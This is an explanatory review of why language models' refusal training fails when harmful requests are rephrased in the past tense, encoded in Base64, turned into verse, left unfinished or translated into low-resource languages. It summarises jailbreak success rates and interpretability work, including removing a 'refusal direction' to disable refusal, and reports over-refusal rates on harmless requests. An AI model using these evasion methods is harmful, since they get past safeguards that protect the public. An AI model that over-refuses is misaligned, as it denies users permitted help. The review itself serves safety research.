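# Why language models refuse many kinds of harmful request but miss the same requests when rephrased or translated

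## How refusal is trained and how researchers look inside a model

Companies train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A trained model will usually turn down direct requests about subjects as different as weapons, fraud and harassment, but it may answer the same requests when they are reworded or translated. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that OpenAI's model o3 refused a technical question about pyrotechnics when the phrasing hinted at a bad purpose, but fully answered a more neutrally worded question asking for the same information. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to none of 200 English requests, but to 13.7% of translations of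 them into other languages.

That gap varies by model. In the same tests, Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both conditions, and Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English (13.0%) than after translation (5.3%). The translated versions also changed some of the wording and details, so the change of language may not explain all of Olmo's 13.7%. Still, some models refuse harmful requests across a very wide range of subjects but fail when a request is put in a different form with almost the same meaning.

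### How developers train a model to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They later fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests, a step called refusal training.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests with model answers, and for harmful requests the model answer is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

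$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer in the training set, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the request and the answer so far. The formula has no term for harm. Training makes refusal words more likely after the harmful requests in the set. How the model responds to new requests then depends on which property of the training requests it uses to predict refusal. That property might be the harm itself or something shallower, such as typical vocabulary. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that stock refusal phrases in the training answers push models towards superficial cues, and that training on the reasons for refusing, without the stock phrase, reduces refusals of harmless requests.

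Supervised fine-tuning can have a large effect with little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites 2023 work in which refusals made up roughly 5% of the training pairs and the trained model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

A second family of methods trains models on human preferences. People compare several answers to the same request, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *RISA* (2026) traces these methods from InstructGPT, which combined preference training with supervised demonstrations, to Safe RLHF, which collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and maximises helpfulness within a limit on harm.

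Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model. It takes pairs of answers to a request $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. For a harmful request the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is compliance; for a harmless request the developer can reverse the two.

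The two stages can teach different things. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that, in Hausa, a model with only the supervised stage wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding DPO cut that to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test. DPO did not make the model's Hausa fluent, because the loss rewards ranking one answer above another, not the quality of either. DPO also does not always reduce over-refusal (refusing a harmless request) this much. When Neuwinger and colleagues put Olmo-3-7B through the same two stages, refusals of harmless requests on one test rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after the supervised stage and fell only to 19.8% after DPO.

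Some developers no longer train models simply to either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for the answer's safety and one for its helpfulness. A clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, while a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail can still score well. This method is meant to make the outcome depend less on how a request is phrased. Most research on how refusal works inside a model, however, uses open models trained to refuse outright.

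Every method trains refusal on few examples compared with the range of requests a model can understand. The training set in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) has 2,889 examples, each in 12 languages, with between 35 and 350 in each of 14 hazard categories. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned models on 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones. Commercial sets are probably much larger, but even they seem unlikely to cover every version of a harmful request. Neuwinger and colleagues' software generates up to 15 harmful variants of a single English request in each of their 44 training languages, or up to 660 versions, not counting changes to the tense, spelling or format.

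Refusal has to generalise from a sample far smaller than the one used in pretraining. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that this imbalance is one cause of failure, because the model's abilities extend to inputs that its refusal training does not reach. They called this hypothesis mismatched generalisation.

### From a request to the first word of a reply

Finding where refusal might break down requires following a request through the model. Nearly all current chat models are transformers. Software splits the text into tokens and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

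The layers do not replace a vector with a new one. They add to it. At each token position there is a running total, the residual stream, and every layer adds its own output to that total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream coming in, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output has joined it, and the formula leaves out some rescaling. Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask how much one component contributed, or delete its contribution and run the rest of the model as before. The numbers in the stream for a particular input are the model's activations.

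The attention part of a layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel (Llama-3.1-8B has 32 per layer). For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. Only heads move information between positions. The other part of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position separately. If the word that marks a request as harmful comes near the beginning, at least one head has to carry that information to later positions before it can affect the reply.

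Where the information arrives also matters. The software wraps each request in a chat template, with a marker before it that opens the user's turn and markers after it that close that turn and open the assistant's. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls all the template tokens after the request post-instruction tokens. These are the last positions before the reply begins, and the final one produces the probabilities for the reply's first token. Because these tokens are the same for every request, if activations at a given one differ between two requests, the difference must have come from the requests.

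### Directions, projections and features

A vector of 4,096 numbers is hard to interpret directly, and examining the numbers one at a time is of limited help because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed combinations of all the numbers.

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers, and the direction for some concept were (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of an activation onto this direction measures how far the activation extends along it. We compute it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which is called taking the dot product. The activation (5, 0) has projection 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. The activation (1, 3) also has projection 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, while (2, −1) has a projection of only 0.4. If the concept is a direction in this model, the first two activations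 contain it equally strongly and the third hardly at all.

Two directions matter most for refusal. A refusal direction stops the model from refusing when it is removed and makes the model refuse when it is added. Harmful and harmless requests differ along a harmfulness direction, whether or not the model refuses them. Researchers usually find a candidate direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They remove it by subtracting each activation's component along that direction. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction found this way can easily mix harmfulness with refusal.

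The idea that models represent concepts as directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation in some settings, but point to counterexamples in which a concept occupies a curved surface or several interacting subspaces. They also warn that finding one direction that steers refusal does not mean that this direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

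Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for many directions at once, without naming the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers label it by examining the text that makes it active.

### What each kind of evidence can show

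A model may answer a harmful request written in an unfamiliar form for at least two reasons, and the reply looks the same either way. In a recognition failure, the model's activations do not separate the harmful request from a harmless one. In an action failure, the activations do separate the two, but the model still does not refuse.

Behavioural tests, which send requests and judge the replies, can therefore show that refusal fails and how often, but not which of these happened. The results also depend on how the replies are judged. Arditi and colleagues scored each reply twice, once by searching for stock phrases of refusal and once by asking another model, Llama Guard 2, whether the content was unsafe. The two scores can disagree, because a garbled reply may contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful. The labels on the requests are also disputable. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked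 safety experts to check a sample of their data, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, so some of the over-refusal in that study is probably reasonable caution.

A probe can help tell the two failures apart. It is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the model's activations with a threshold, that learns to predict some property of the input. High accuracy on new examples means the activations contain information about that property. The probe in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) distinguished refusals from non-refusals with over 95% accuracy on held-out data. But its non-refusal examples came from harmless prompts, so it may have been detecting harmlessness as much as the absence of refusal.

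This confusion is common with probes, but researchers can partly guard against it. They can train the same probe on random labels to see how accurate it can be through flexibility alone, or test it on requests that have only one of the two properties. Neither test shows whether the model uses the information, because later layers may ignore information that a probe can easily detect. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form too complicated for the probe.

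To find out what a model uses, researchers change its internal activations and observe the effect on its output. They may remove or add a direction, silence an attention head, or copy activations from one input into another (activation patching). Arditi and colleagues removed and added a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. This happened both in families whose developers had used fine-tuning, such as Qwen, and in families whose developers had used preference optimisation, such as Llama.

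Intervening on a model gives much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but that evidence has gaps. An intervention may do nothing because the model has a second pathway that does the same job, and one that works may have done so by disturbing several things at once. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found on one set of inputs may not transfer to another. This is especially important here because rephrased and translated requests differ from the inputs used to find the direction.

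Of these methods, only training experiments can show what would have changed the outcome. Researchers train copies of a model, changing one part of the training, and compare the results. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same prompts with and without written reasoning before the decision to refuse. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that they posed both plainly and in several disguises, the share of harmful answers was 34.3% without the reasoning and 6.7% with it. On WildJailbreak, a second set of adversarial requests, the share fell only from 47.8% to 45.3%. This difference is a good reason to distrust any single test of generalisation.

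A preference method did better than both, at 1.2% and 21.8%. That method needs pairs of answers, so the researchers had to train it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, and some of the gain could come from the data.

To see how training with reasoning had changed the model internally, Nguyen and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each version. In all three model families they tested, the direction from the version trained with reasoning differed more from the other two directions than those two differed from each other.

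## Behavioural tests: harm categories, past tense and unusual formats

Refusal training works best on plain requests in English, which are probably the closest to the training examples. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested eight chat models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with 10 categories of harm, including malware, fraud, harassment and disinformation. With GPT-4 as the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B gave no harmful answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave one each, Phi-3-Mini gave 6, and R2D2, a research model, gave 23.

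*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 25 models, mostly from 2025, were given 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories. The models gave unsafe answers to 8.1% of the requests. The rate ranged from 5.1% for specialised advice to 12.4% for defamation, so these models, as a group, had also learned to refuse requests in every category. Individual models differed more, from 0.8% for two of OpenAI's models to 22.9% for one of Mistral's.

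Near-zero rates of harmful answers on a public benchmark may overstate how well safety training generalises, though. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, suspect that developers trained some recent models on the JailbreakBench requests. In their tests, GPT-4o answered none of the 100 requests on a first attempt, and only 3 when each was repeated 100 times. The older Mistral 7B answered 35 on a first attempt. If they are right, some of the apparent generalisation across harm categories comes from having seen the test requests in training.

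### The past-tense test

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each request as a question about how people had done the thing in the past. They made 20 attempts per request, with random variation in both the rewriting and the target model's replies, and counted the attack on a request as successful if at least one reply was harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds. Most studies of this kind report it, but they allow very different numbers of attempts.

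GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, with 10 for a reply that fully carried out the original request. In case the results depended on this judge, the researchers also assessed replies with Llama-3 70B, which they told to count a reply as a success only if it gave specific harmful details, and with a simple program that looks for stock refusal phrases. The table gives attack success rates from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in per cent.

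| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 70B judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |
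| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 56 |

Llama-3 8B did best, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers gave it standing instructions to avoid harmful content and ran the other models with their usual ones. R2D2 did worst as judged by GPT-4, even though its developers had trained it specifically against attacks that append optimised strings of characters to a request. GPT-4o also resisted such strings much better than it resisted past-tense requests. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the strings worked on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% with GPT-4o, while past-tense versions worked on 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two models to block the older attack seems not to have covered a change of tense.

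The jump from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o came from both the new wording and the extra attempts, but mostly from the wording. One past-tense version per request reached 57%. Repeating a direct request does very little, and Addepalli and colleagues got 3% from 100 repeats. The other 19 past-tense attempts added 31 points, and success rates often levelled off after about 10 attempts.

Those 19 attempts added surprisingly little. If every attempt on every request had an independent 57% chance of success, all 20 would fail with probability $0.43^{20}$, about 1 in 20 million, and the attack success rate would be practically 100%. It was 88%, so the chance of success must differ greatly from request to request. GPT-4o must have answered some requests in most of their past-tense versions, and it gave no harmful answer to any of the 20 versions of 12 others. More attempts might have succeeded on those 12,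 since a request with a 10% chance of success per attempt still has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 100% on GPT-4o when they allowed 100 attempts on a different set of 50 requests.

The judges' scores also differ, often by more than 20 points. This changes the ranking of the models as well as the level. R2D2 is the worst model by GPT-4's scores, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are worse by Llama-3 70B's. Even a baseline of zero can depend on the judge and the version of the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered none of the 100 direct requests by GPT-4's count here, but Addepalli and colleagues, using a different judge and possibly a different release of the model, found that it answered 29 of them. Past-tense versions still raised the rate on every model under all three judges.

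### What a historical question asks for

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a harmful answer. A model that explains how people once did something harmful hasn't necessarily failed, because this is a normal subject for a historian and a good answer may be of little use to anyone who wants to do it today.

Published examples fall on both sides of this line. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published some of the replies it counted as failures. When asked how people had promoted racism in the past, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 listed methods such as discriminatory laws, segregated institutions and pseudoscience, much as a school textbook would. When asked about restaurant owners who had deceived health inspectors, OpenAI's o4-mini described methods of forgery and tampering in enough detail for a reader to copy them. The statistics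 count both as successful past-tense attacks, but only the second looks like a real failure.

The same difficulty affects the results for o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Judged by GPT-4, past-tense requests had success rates of 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, about as high as on GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion warn that many of the replies would have been less useful to an attacker, such as general advice on how to write a harmful article instead of the article itself. They conclude that reasoning made the o1 models' answers less informative without making refusals much more common.

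In the successful cases, summaries of the models' reasoning tended to acknowledge that the request might be harmful, but the models then answered anyway because the question was historical. This is an early hint of an action failure, though a summary of written reasoning is weak evidence about what a model's activations represent. The separate filter that screened requests before they reached the o1 models also blocked fewer past-tense requests, 27% on average compared with 78% of direct ones.

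Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, provides better evidence that refusal depends on what an answer would provide. The study took requests for usable content (instructions, code or text to send) that commercial models refused on only some attempts. A model then rewrote 265 of them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The target models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts. Based on how often the models had refused the originals, Jordan calculates that they would have answered about 29 on all four attempts if the rewriting had made no difference.

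None of these requests came from the benchmarks' most harmful tier, so the finding applies to borderline cases. The effect is very large, at 263 out of 265, but some of it could come from the rewording alone, because Jordan didn't test rewritten versions that still asked for usable content.

Past-tense rewriting often makes a similar change by turning an order to produce something into a question about how people produced it. This change probably explains part of the result on GPT-4o but is unlikely to explain most of it, since Llama-3 70B was instructed to ignore replies without specific harmful details and still counted 65% of the requests as successes.

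### Tense, paraphrase and tone

The future-tense results help to separate the effect of tense from that of the other changes made in rewriting. As judged by GPT-4, future-tense requests succeeded less often than past-tense ones on every model. On most models they still succeeded far more often than direct requests, with rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 59% on Gemma-2 9B. For these models, something that both versions share must account for much of the effect, perhaps that both are questions instead of orders, or that neither is about the present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clear exception, with harmful answers to 5% of the requests in the future tense and 53% in the past tense. For this model, the past tense in particular seems to matter.

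Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why models refuse harmful requests less often when they are phrased in the past tense. Refusal training sets may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or models may treat a plan as more dangerous than a past event. Outsiders can't tell which is right without access to the training sets.

Ordinary paraphrase has a much weaker effect than the past tense. Addepalli and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 1,000 paraphrases of each of the same 100 requests, without instructing it to get around refusals. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to an average of 2.2% of the paraphrases, compared with 57% for a single past-tense version of each request. The two studies used different judges and sampling settings, but these differences seem far too small to explain the gap.

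In the same experiment, 67% of the requests got a harmful answer for at least one of their 1,000 paraphrases. Only 38% had at least 10 successful paraphrases, and only 6% had at least 100. So GPT-4o's refusals mostly carried over to new wordings, and a small number of requests accounted for many of the failures. Still, someone willing to try hundreds of versions would have succeeded on most of the requests.

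Addepalli and colleagues also generated related questions that included details from harmful answers. These did better. On GPT-4o, at least one question succeeded for 89% of the requests, and an average of 36 in 1,000 questions succeeded. The judge scored each reply against the new question rather than the original, so some of the successes may answer a different request. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate fell when the researchers counted only questions close in meaning to the original. We would expect this if models refuse less often as questions move further in meaning from the training examples, but a stricter cut-off also leaves fewer questions to try, which would lower the rate anyway.

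In both studies the result depended on the category of harm. Past-tense versions succeeded almost every time on malware, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Plain paraphrases of the malware requests worked on GPT-4 for 80% of them, compared with 20% for harassment and 10% for disinformation. (There are only 10 requests in each category, so a single request moves these figures by 10 points.)

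Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the difference to requests in the better-protected categories containing more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. The past-tense attack may also work less well on harassment and disinformation because those requests usually ask for a piece of writing, and a historical question is a poor way to get one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did find that the attack was sometimes less effective on very specific requests, such as one for a poem praising a particular event. But a paraphrase can still ask for the piece of writing, and harassment and disinformation were also among the categories better protected against paraphrases, which favours the explanation based on words.

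Tone seems to matter less than the headline results suggest. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) tested 16 models on harmful requests rewritten in 11 emotional or social styles, such as fearful, polite or threatening. On 200 requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark, the attack success rate for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 10.5% with neutral wording to 63.0% with the restyled versions.

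These figures appear to count a request as a success if any of the 11 styles worked, because the rates for single styles are far lower. Averaged over all the models, those rates range from 2.3% (passive-aggressive) to 13.8% (curious). The average for neutral wording, calculated from the 16 models' results, is 10.4%. The curious, fearful and compassionate styles had higher rates than that, and the other eight had lower ones. Most of the reported rise therefore seems to come from having 11 chances instead of one. Hostile styles had some of the lowest rates, so a threatening tone probably makes refusal more likely.

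### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

A theory of these failures has to explain why changing a request's tense gets past refusals so much more often than paraphrasing it. Under Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation hypothesis, refusal training would generalise to most paraphrases but not to past-tense requests.

If the hypothesis is right, a form of request should defeat refusal only in models that can read it. Wei and colleagues tested this with encodings, using 32 harmful requests and labelling every reply by hand. When they encoded both the request and the reply in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that look random to a human reader, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% for the direct versions. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, but 91% of its outcomes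 were unclear and it failed on harmless encoded requests too, so it wasn't safer in any useful sense. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, but its refusal training didn't cover that ability. With ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, even GPT-4's replies were mostly unclear (62%).

The results fit the hypothesis less well when only the request was in Base64 and the reply was in ordinary text. The success rates were then just 9% for GPT-4 and 0% for Claude, so encoding the request alone usually did not prevent refusal, and much of the effect depended on the form of the reply. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal depends partly on the words the model has already written in its answer.

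If the hypothesis is right, adding the missing form to refusal training should also fix the failure, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense examples did fix it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also propose that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but differently in the past and present tenses. This would explain why refusal training might extend to a new language and not to a new tense, but they didn't examine any model's activations.

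Wei and colleagues describe a second kind of failure, competing objectives, which does not depend on unfamiliar input. Developers train chat models to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A request can make these aims conflict, for example by adding harmless-looking rules about the form of the reply that leave no natural way to begin a refusal. Once the model has started to comply, a sudden refusal is an unlikely continuation of the text. With rules of this kind, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed the rules and changed nothing else, the rate was 0%.

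Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives call for different remedies. Broader refusal training might fix mismatched generalisation, at least for the forms of request that developers think to include. Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives are harder to remove because the conflict lies in what the training rewards, so more data would not resolve it. They expect larger models to solve neither problem.

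Unfinished sentences illustrate competing objectives. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) compared complete harmful questions with versions that broke off mid-sentence. All the open models tested gave harmful replies more often to the unfinished versions, though newer models did better on both. When the models refused, they tended to finish the sentence first, including its harmful content. Fragments that led into a method or a list of steps were the most dangerous, while those that introduced a hypothetical case or a correction were safer than the complete question. The models had no trouble reading any of these fragments, and the difference seems to come from how awkward a refusal would sound as the next few words.

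Many cases are hard to assign to one failure or the other. Asking for the answer in JSON, a data format for computer programs, raised the rate to 34% for GPT-4 and 9% for Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues mention JSON as an example of mismatched generalisation, because refusal training probably includes few JSON replies. But asking for JSON is also an instruction about format, and an ordinary refusal would break it. The past tense is similarly ambiguous. Andriushchenko and Flammarion classify it as mismatched generalisation, but the o1 models' summaries mention possible harm and then treat historical questions as acceptable.

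A more basic weakness is that outsiders can't check what a company's refusal training contains, so anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying the input must have been outside the training set. Wei and colleagues accept that their evidence from commercial models is indirect and call for similar work on open models.

### Verse, and how newer models do

Bisconti and colleagues ran the largest test of a single change of form. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn all 1,200 of their requests into verse, with imagery in place of literal wording and a clear instruction at the end. Unsafe answers rose from 8.1% for the original requests to 43.1% for the verse versions. Each of the 25 models saw each version once, so extra attempts can't explain the increase. The rate rose in every category, least for sexual content (from 11.9% to 36.5%) and most for privacy (from 8.1% to 52.8%).

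The study had no control in which DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the requests in prose, so it can't separate the effect of verse from that of rewriting, metaphor or a story-like setting. The three models that judged the replies could also count any reply that went along with a harmful request as unsafe, even if it gave no specific harmful detail.

The effect of verse depended most on the developer. The share of unsafe answers rose from 9.9% in prose to 72.0% in verse for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 6.1% of the requests in verse, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.6%, fewer than in prose. Bisconti and colleagues note that smaller models often did better than larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because they couldn't identify the request in the poem. That would match GPT-3.5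 Turbo's results with Base64. However, the larger of the two Qwen models did better than the smaller (55.4% against 69.1%).

The same group initially attributed the verse results to mismatched generalisation. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) adds a test with harmful requests inside stories. The group describes the stories as mainly a case of competing objectives, but thinks both mechanisms probably operate in both tests.

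Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in the 2024 past-tense study, so its rates are out of date, but the weakness was still present in 2025. In that year's exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI put 60 prohibited questions to each model in about 20 variations, with some of the companies' external safeguards switched off. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust and resisted most changes of style, requests for JSON and translations, but they were weakest against the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted the past tense better and failed mainly on encodings such as Base64, a few translations and combinations of several attacks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before replying, were much more consistently vulnerable to the past tense.

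OpenAI's staff also read many of the apparent failures by hand and concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the small overall gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. The automatic grader tended to mark a reply as harmful when the model politely redirected the user instead of refusing bluntly, so automatic scores become harder to trust as refusals become less formulaic.

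As of 2026, the simpler methods have largely stopped working on at least one leading system. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a follow-up test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the paper's own multi-stage attack remained partly effective. Every other method tested either failed or was blocked before the request reached the model. Such blocks protect the public, but they prevent a test of the whole system from showing whether the model itself would have refused.

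Recent models are also still sensitive to context on milder requests. In August 2026, Jordan asked nine commercial models for a critical opinion about some class of institutions, a request they sometimes refuse, and used the same wording in every case. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly, and 65.8% of the time when it had just refused a more extreme version of the request. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same sequence reduced compliance from 24.7% to 1.7%.

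## Behavioural tests: requests in low-resource languages

Translation is in one way a cleaner test than rewording, because a good translation keeps the meaning, tense and format of a request, whereas putting it in the past tense slightly changes its meaning. If a model refuses the English request but answers the translated one, the change of language is the most likely cause, provided the translation is accurate and the judge understands the reply. Both conditions are hard to meet in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

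### GPT-4 and the 79% figure

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public benchmark, into 12 languages. They sent each version to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, translated the reply back into English and labelled it by hand. They counted a reply as a harmful answer if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harm or suggested at least one step towards it. They used a published scheme to group the languages by how much labelled and unlabelled text each has. The table gives the percentage of replies of each kind.

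| Language | Group | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Low | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | Low | 28.8 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | Middle | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Thai | Middle | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
| Hebrew | Middle | 7.1 | 91.9 | 1.0 |
| Ukrainian | Middle | 2.3 | 96.0 | 1.7 |
| Hindi | High | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
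| Arabic | High | 3.7 | 93.8 | 2.5 |
| Mandarin | High | 2.7 | 96.0 | 1.3 |
| Italian | High | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| English | High | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's best-known result, a success rate of 79% in low-resource languages, counts a request as a success if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of four languages, which gives an attacker four tries. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, for Zulu, and the average of the four was 35%. Counted the same way, the middle group reached 22% and the high-resource group (without English) 11%, with single-language averages of 8% and 3%. GPT-4 answered far more requests in the low-resource languages on either count, but comparing the 79% with a rate for one language would be misleading.

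If success in each of the four languages had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been 84%. The actual rate is only a little lower, so the requests that got past GPT-4's refusals mostly differed from one language to another. Repeated past-tense attempts on GPT-4o, by contrast, kept succeeding on some requests and failing on others. The success of a translated request must therefore have depended largely on factors specific to the language, perhaps including accidents of translation.

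GPT-4's refusals also fell much further than its harmful answers rose. In Hmong it refused only 4.6% of the requests, but two thirds of its replies were unclear. Some repeated phrases or made no sense, and others only identified the language or translated the request into English. Of the clear replies, 86% in Hmong and 76% in Zulu answered the request. The table shows fewer harmful answers in Hmong than in Zulu mainly because GPT-4 was worse at Hmong. The true refusal rates may be lower, because Yong and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if GPT-4 wrote that it didn't understand the language.

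Some of the harmful answers were only mildly harmful. In one published example, a request in Zulu asked for a tool to get around government censorship, and GPT-4 suggested a VPN. Yong and colleagues also tested a well-known role-play instruction in English, which worked on 56% of the requests and produced more detailed answers than translation did. They suspect this is because GPT-4 writes better in English.

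The low-resource group had the highest combined rate in 15 of 16 topics and tied with the middle group in the other. Misinformation was among the three topics with the highest rates, although it was one of the categories better protected against paraphrases and past-tense rewording. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's suggestion that conspicuous words protect some categories, since translation replaces those words.

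Yong and colleagues regard their result as mismatched generalisation, because GPT-4 could understand and write these languages well enough to help but had not learned to refuse in them. OpenAI seems to have missed this weakness at the time. Base64 encoding had worked on 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests but worked on only 0.2% of Yong and colleagues', probably because OpenAI had already dealt with it.

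### Unsafe answers by resource level

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the same release of GPT-4 and found much lower rates. They had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages. Most of the requests came from Anthropic's records of deliberate attempts to get harmful replies from a model. They classed a language as high-resource if it made up over 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, medium-resource if it made up 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%.

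GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the requests in English, and to an average of 3.6% in the high-resource languages, 4.1% in the medium-resource ones and 10.2% in the low-resource ones. For ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates in the same order were 0.6%, 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9%.

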